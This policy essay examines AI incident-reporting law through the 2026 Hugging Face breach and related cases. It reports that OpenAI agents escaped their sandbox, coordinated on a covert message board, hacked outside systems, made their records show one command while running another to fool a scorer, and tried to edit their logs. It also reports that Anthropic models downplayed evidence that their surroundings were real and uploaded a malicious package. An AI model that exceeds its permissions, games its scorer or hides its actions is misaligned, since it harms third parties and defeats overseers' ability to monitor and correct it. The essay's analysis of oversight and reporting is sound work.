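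OpenAI has published an unusually detailed chronology in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. It shows several earlier chances to catch the problem:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents in separate runs left notes for each other, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
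- On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board and probing the internal network. On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents got back onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
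- On 16 July Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, announced that an AI agent had attacked it.
- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to its own agents. The next day the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

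OpenAI asked the victim about the attack three days before realising that its own agents had carried it out. OpenAI's leaders had dealt with the 5 July break-in without understanding what the message board was. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The chronology also shows how hard it is to say when a company "discovers" an incident. A team saw part of the incident in May, security responders saw more in June, and the leadership understood it on 20 July. A reporting law that starts its deadline at discovery should specify whose knowledge counts. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, a company that is slow to inform them gets more time to report.

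OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It also notified EU authorities.

### Anthropic's four breaches

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed the first of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The last disclosure came on 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that the testers told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models played down evidence that their surroundings were real. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

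Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour reckless and misaligned, and found no attempt at concealment. There has been no outside investigation comparable to the one at OpenAI. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt another to check its records, although Anthropic may already have been investigating.

### California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the law did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either. A spokesperson for the office told the site that SB 53 isn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

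Lawyers had been less certain. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the definition of a critical safety incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Their analysis also covers New York and Illinois, whose laws use the same definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm at a level this breach did not reach. Only the fourth, which covers deception that subverts a developer's controls or monitoring, could apply.

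In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They thought the exception for tests designed to elicit deception arguably did not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking. The exception is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest requirement to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk.

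On 26 August, 16 days after Snow gave the state's answer, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provided better evidence about deception. It found that agents had learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. They mainly aimed to fool the automated scorer and rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A prosecutor could argue that the scorer is one of the developer's controls, while OpenAI could argue that it only marks tests. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which fits poorly with the view that it revealed no material increase in catastrophic risk. But SB 53 sets a very high threshold for catastrophe, and nobody has shown that this breach made such a catastrophe more likely.

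The officials may have read the statute correctly. The larger problem is that nobody could apply it properly until investigators had examined the agents' records, and the law does not require an investigation. Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a high-risk field, or reveals a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach meets all three tests, and the RubyGems attack meets at least the first.

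OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would cover the Hugging Face incident and perhaps the attempted theft of keys at RubyGems. It would probably leave out the wiki incident, where nothing confidential was at stake, and the warnings of May and June, when the agents were mostly attacking OpenAI's own systems.

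Other officials are pursuing the matter without a report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for records, with little success. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Reportable in Europe, perhaps by luck

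*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The main doubt is whether Article 55 covers unreleased models, since OpenAI never released the internal model that did most of the damage. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test.

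A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two days before the main attack, and agents running Sol copied some private data out of Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Sol's involvement strengthens the case for a duty to report. If OpenAI had tested only the internal model that week, Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same breach, but the duty would have been much more doubtful. A law should not depend on which other models were in the test.

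The European Commission has followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report by Rapporteur cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

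These are sensible questions, and the first one shows how little the Commission had learned from the reporting system. A regulator with a working system would already know how many reportable incidents there had been. The answers will also be the companies' own accounts. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to check such accounts, and to move on to evaluations and fines if necessary.

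### Six days at OpenAI

The only outside investigation of agents' behaviour at Hugging Face took place because OpenAI invited it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. Nor could they search the company's systems themselves, although OpenAI answered several requests for more data.

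About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but wrongly believed the scorer would check their method. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small trials.

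OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, during which the team worked with about 285 selected transcripts. It invited the team back twice, and on the last visit provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, including some the team already had. METR says the extra visits greatly deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report substantially. For example, the team had thought that a name found throughout the message board referred to a phase of a project, but learned on the third visit that it belonged to an agent. A public investigator therefore needs a right to return and ask for more data, since a single visit with data chosen by the company can leave investigators confident in a wrong conclusion.

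The scope was much narrower than the incident. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards of May and the agents' takeover of an OpenAI computing cluster on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour and excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had handled its investigation, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. So the public has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the June run continue. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

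OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that its judgement calls during editing were affected by the concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, though it stands by its conclusions. A body with a legal right to investigate would not have this concern, because it would not need an invitation.

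Nobody could read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, but it made errors that they did not notice for some time. Sol had also taken part in the attack. An official investigator should have a different company's model repeat the important parts of the analysis, even if Sol had no tendency to excuse other agents.

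The team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. At that price, the 25 investigations a year in the earlier staffing example would cost $10 million in computing alone, CAISSI's entire annual budget. Most incidents would cost much less, but a regulator that expects even one case of this size has to set money aside for it.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI proposes seven changes to reporting laws in the EU and the American states. The incidents give some idea of what each would have achieved.

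1. Require reports of near misses. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the main attack on Hugging Face. A near-miss duty with California's 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to report on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, while a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June. Even then, an official would have had to see a danger that OpenAI's own responders had missed.
2. Cover training, evaluation and internal use. This is the clearest improvement, because the Hugging Face breach and all four of Anthropic's happened during tests, and OpenAI's agents built their first message board during training.
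3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events. Hugging Face got one on the developer's terms. At RubyGems, outside researchers had to work from what the attackers had left in public.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something. This would have helped RubyGems most, since its team noticed the attack immediately but could not identify the attacker. Agents that escape can use other people's accounts and servers, as they did in July, so a label attached to each agent isn't enough. The developer also needs complete records of its agents' outside connections.
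5. Specify what data developers must keep. Most of METR's transcripts had small gaps, and the agents had tried to edit their own records. A developer should therefore store a copy where its agents can't reach it.
6. Try out safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly. These might have brought the RubyGems attack to light sooner if OpenAI knew about it, and would have made no difference if it did not.
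7. Require a plan to fix the failure, check that the developer carries it out, and share the lessons. OpenAI closed the known routes on 5 and 6 July, and agents were out again by 8 July. An outside check might have caught this, but only if it had taken place before the tests resumed.

On this evidence, the second, fourth and fifth changes look most useful because they would help a developer discover its own incidents. The other duties would have little effect without that.

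### Volume, secrecy and liability

One objection is that broader duties would give officials more reports than they could handle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that reporting systems can be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. In its issue brief, the Forum treats incident reporting, information sharing and incident response as separate tools. Slides on NIST's website contain a similar warning about duties that companies trigger by accident and deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis.

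The known number of incidents is manageable. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens across the major AI companies, far fewer than the 500 reports a year in the staffing example. But the number of reports would depend on how a law required incidents to be counted. If every agent that left its sandbox needed its own report, the Hugging Face breach alone could have produced hundreds. One report for each common cause, stating how many agents were involved, would be enough. METR proposes that companies log all incidents and investigate only the most serious in depth. For emergencies, Arnold and Llerena suggest reporting in stages, much as NIS2 requires.

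Some incident details may need to stay secret, because an agent's reasoning can reveal how a company trains its models, and an account of a break-in can teach others to repeat it. OpenAI let METR read unredacted transcripts but allowed it to publish no more than 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained over 100. METR could therefore draw conclusions from material that the public never saw. A law could keep this compromise but let the regulator, rather than the developer, decide what to withhold.

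Too much secrecy between governments would also be a problem, because the incidents involved a German website, an Australian health portal and British public documents, while the developers were American. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. They also complain that some American state laws restrict what officials can pass on about companies' internal use of models, even to the federal government.

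Developers have good reason to fear that a report will become evidence against them. OpenAI published far more than the law required and now faces an investigation by the attorney general. Arnold and Llerena observe that a voluntary system exposes companies that share information to more scrutiny than those that don't. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

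The EU's reporting template offers a milder reassurance, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may ease the concerns of a company's lawyers a little, but it doesn't prevent lawsuits.

Complete immunity would go too far, since Hugging Face had to repair damage it did not cause and should be able to claim compensation. A narrower safe harbour could follow CIRCIA in barring regulators from basing a fine on the report itself, while leaving victims' claims intact. This protection should expire quickly, because a developer that comes forward only after outsiders have traced an attack to it has given the public nothing that deserves protection.

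### Australia's proposed regulator

Australia's government has responded to the Medicare breach by proposing an AI safety regulator, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. This goes further than the British and German approach of starting with an institute that has no powers. Australia is going further because relying on goodwill had left its government unaware of an intrusion into a public health system for about three months.

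The breach also suggests that the regulator's reporting duty would have to bind foreign developers whenever their agents affect systems in Australia. The EU's rule depends on whether a model is on the market, so copying it would leave out an escaped research model that nobody can buy. Because a developer may not know what its agents have done, organisations that run sensitive systems should also report suspicious automated activity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) similarly counts users and victims, as well as companies, among those who should be able to report.

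A new regulator would take time to build, and legislation would probably come first. In the meantime, Parliament could pass a short law requiring developers to notify an existing agency of incidents. This would be hard to enforce against a company on another continent, so Australia would benefit from an agreement to receive relevant reports from the EU. The EU's AI Office could then alert Australia to incidents involving that company that might have reached Australian systems.

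### Incidents nobody has disclosed

The known cases cannot show how often frontier models break into other people's systems, because they came to light when a victim noticed something, researchers found public traces, or a developer chose to disclose them. Thousands of strange packages on a busy software site attract attention, but an agent that quietly copied a file from a small company with no security team might go unnoticed.

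The public cannot compare developers by counting their disclosures. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Its agents might misbehave more than other developers' agents, or the company might search harder for incidents or be more willing to publish them. KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not mean they had had no incidents, and Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

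Delays also hide recent incidents. It took four months for anyone to publicly link the RubyGems attack to OpenAI. If that delay is typical, most incidents since early August would still have been unknown at the start of December, so having few publicly known incidents from the autumn would not be evidence of improvement.

A regulator could get a better estimate by searching a random sample of a developer's agent runs for incidents the company had not reported. As with failed capability tests, finding no incidents in 3,000 independent runs would still be consistent with a true rate of about 0.1%. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. At that rate, 50,000 agents would produce 50 unreported incidents.
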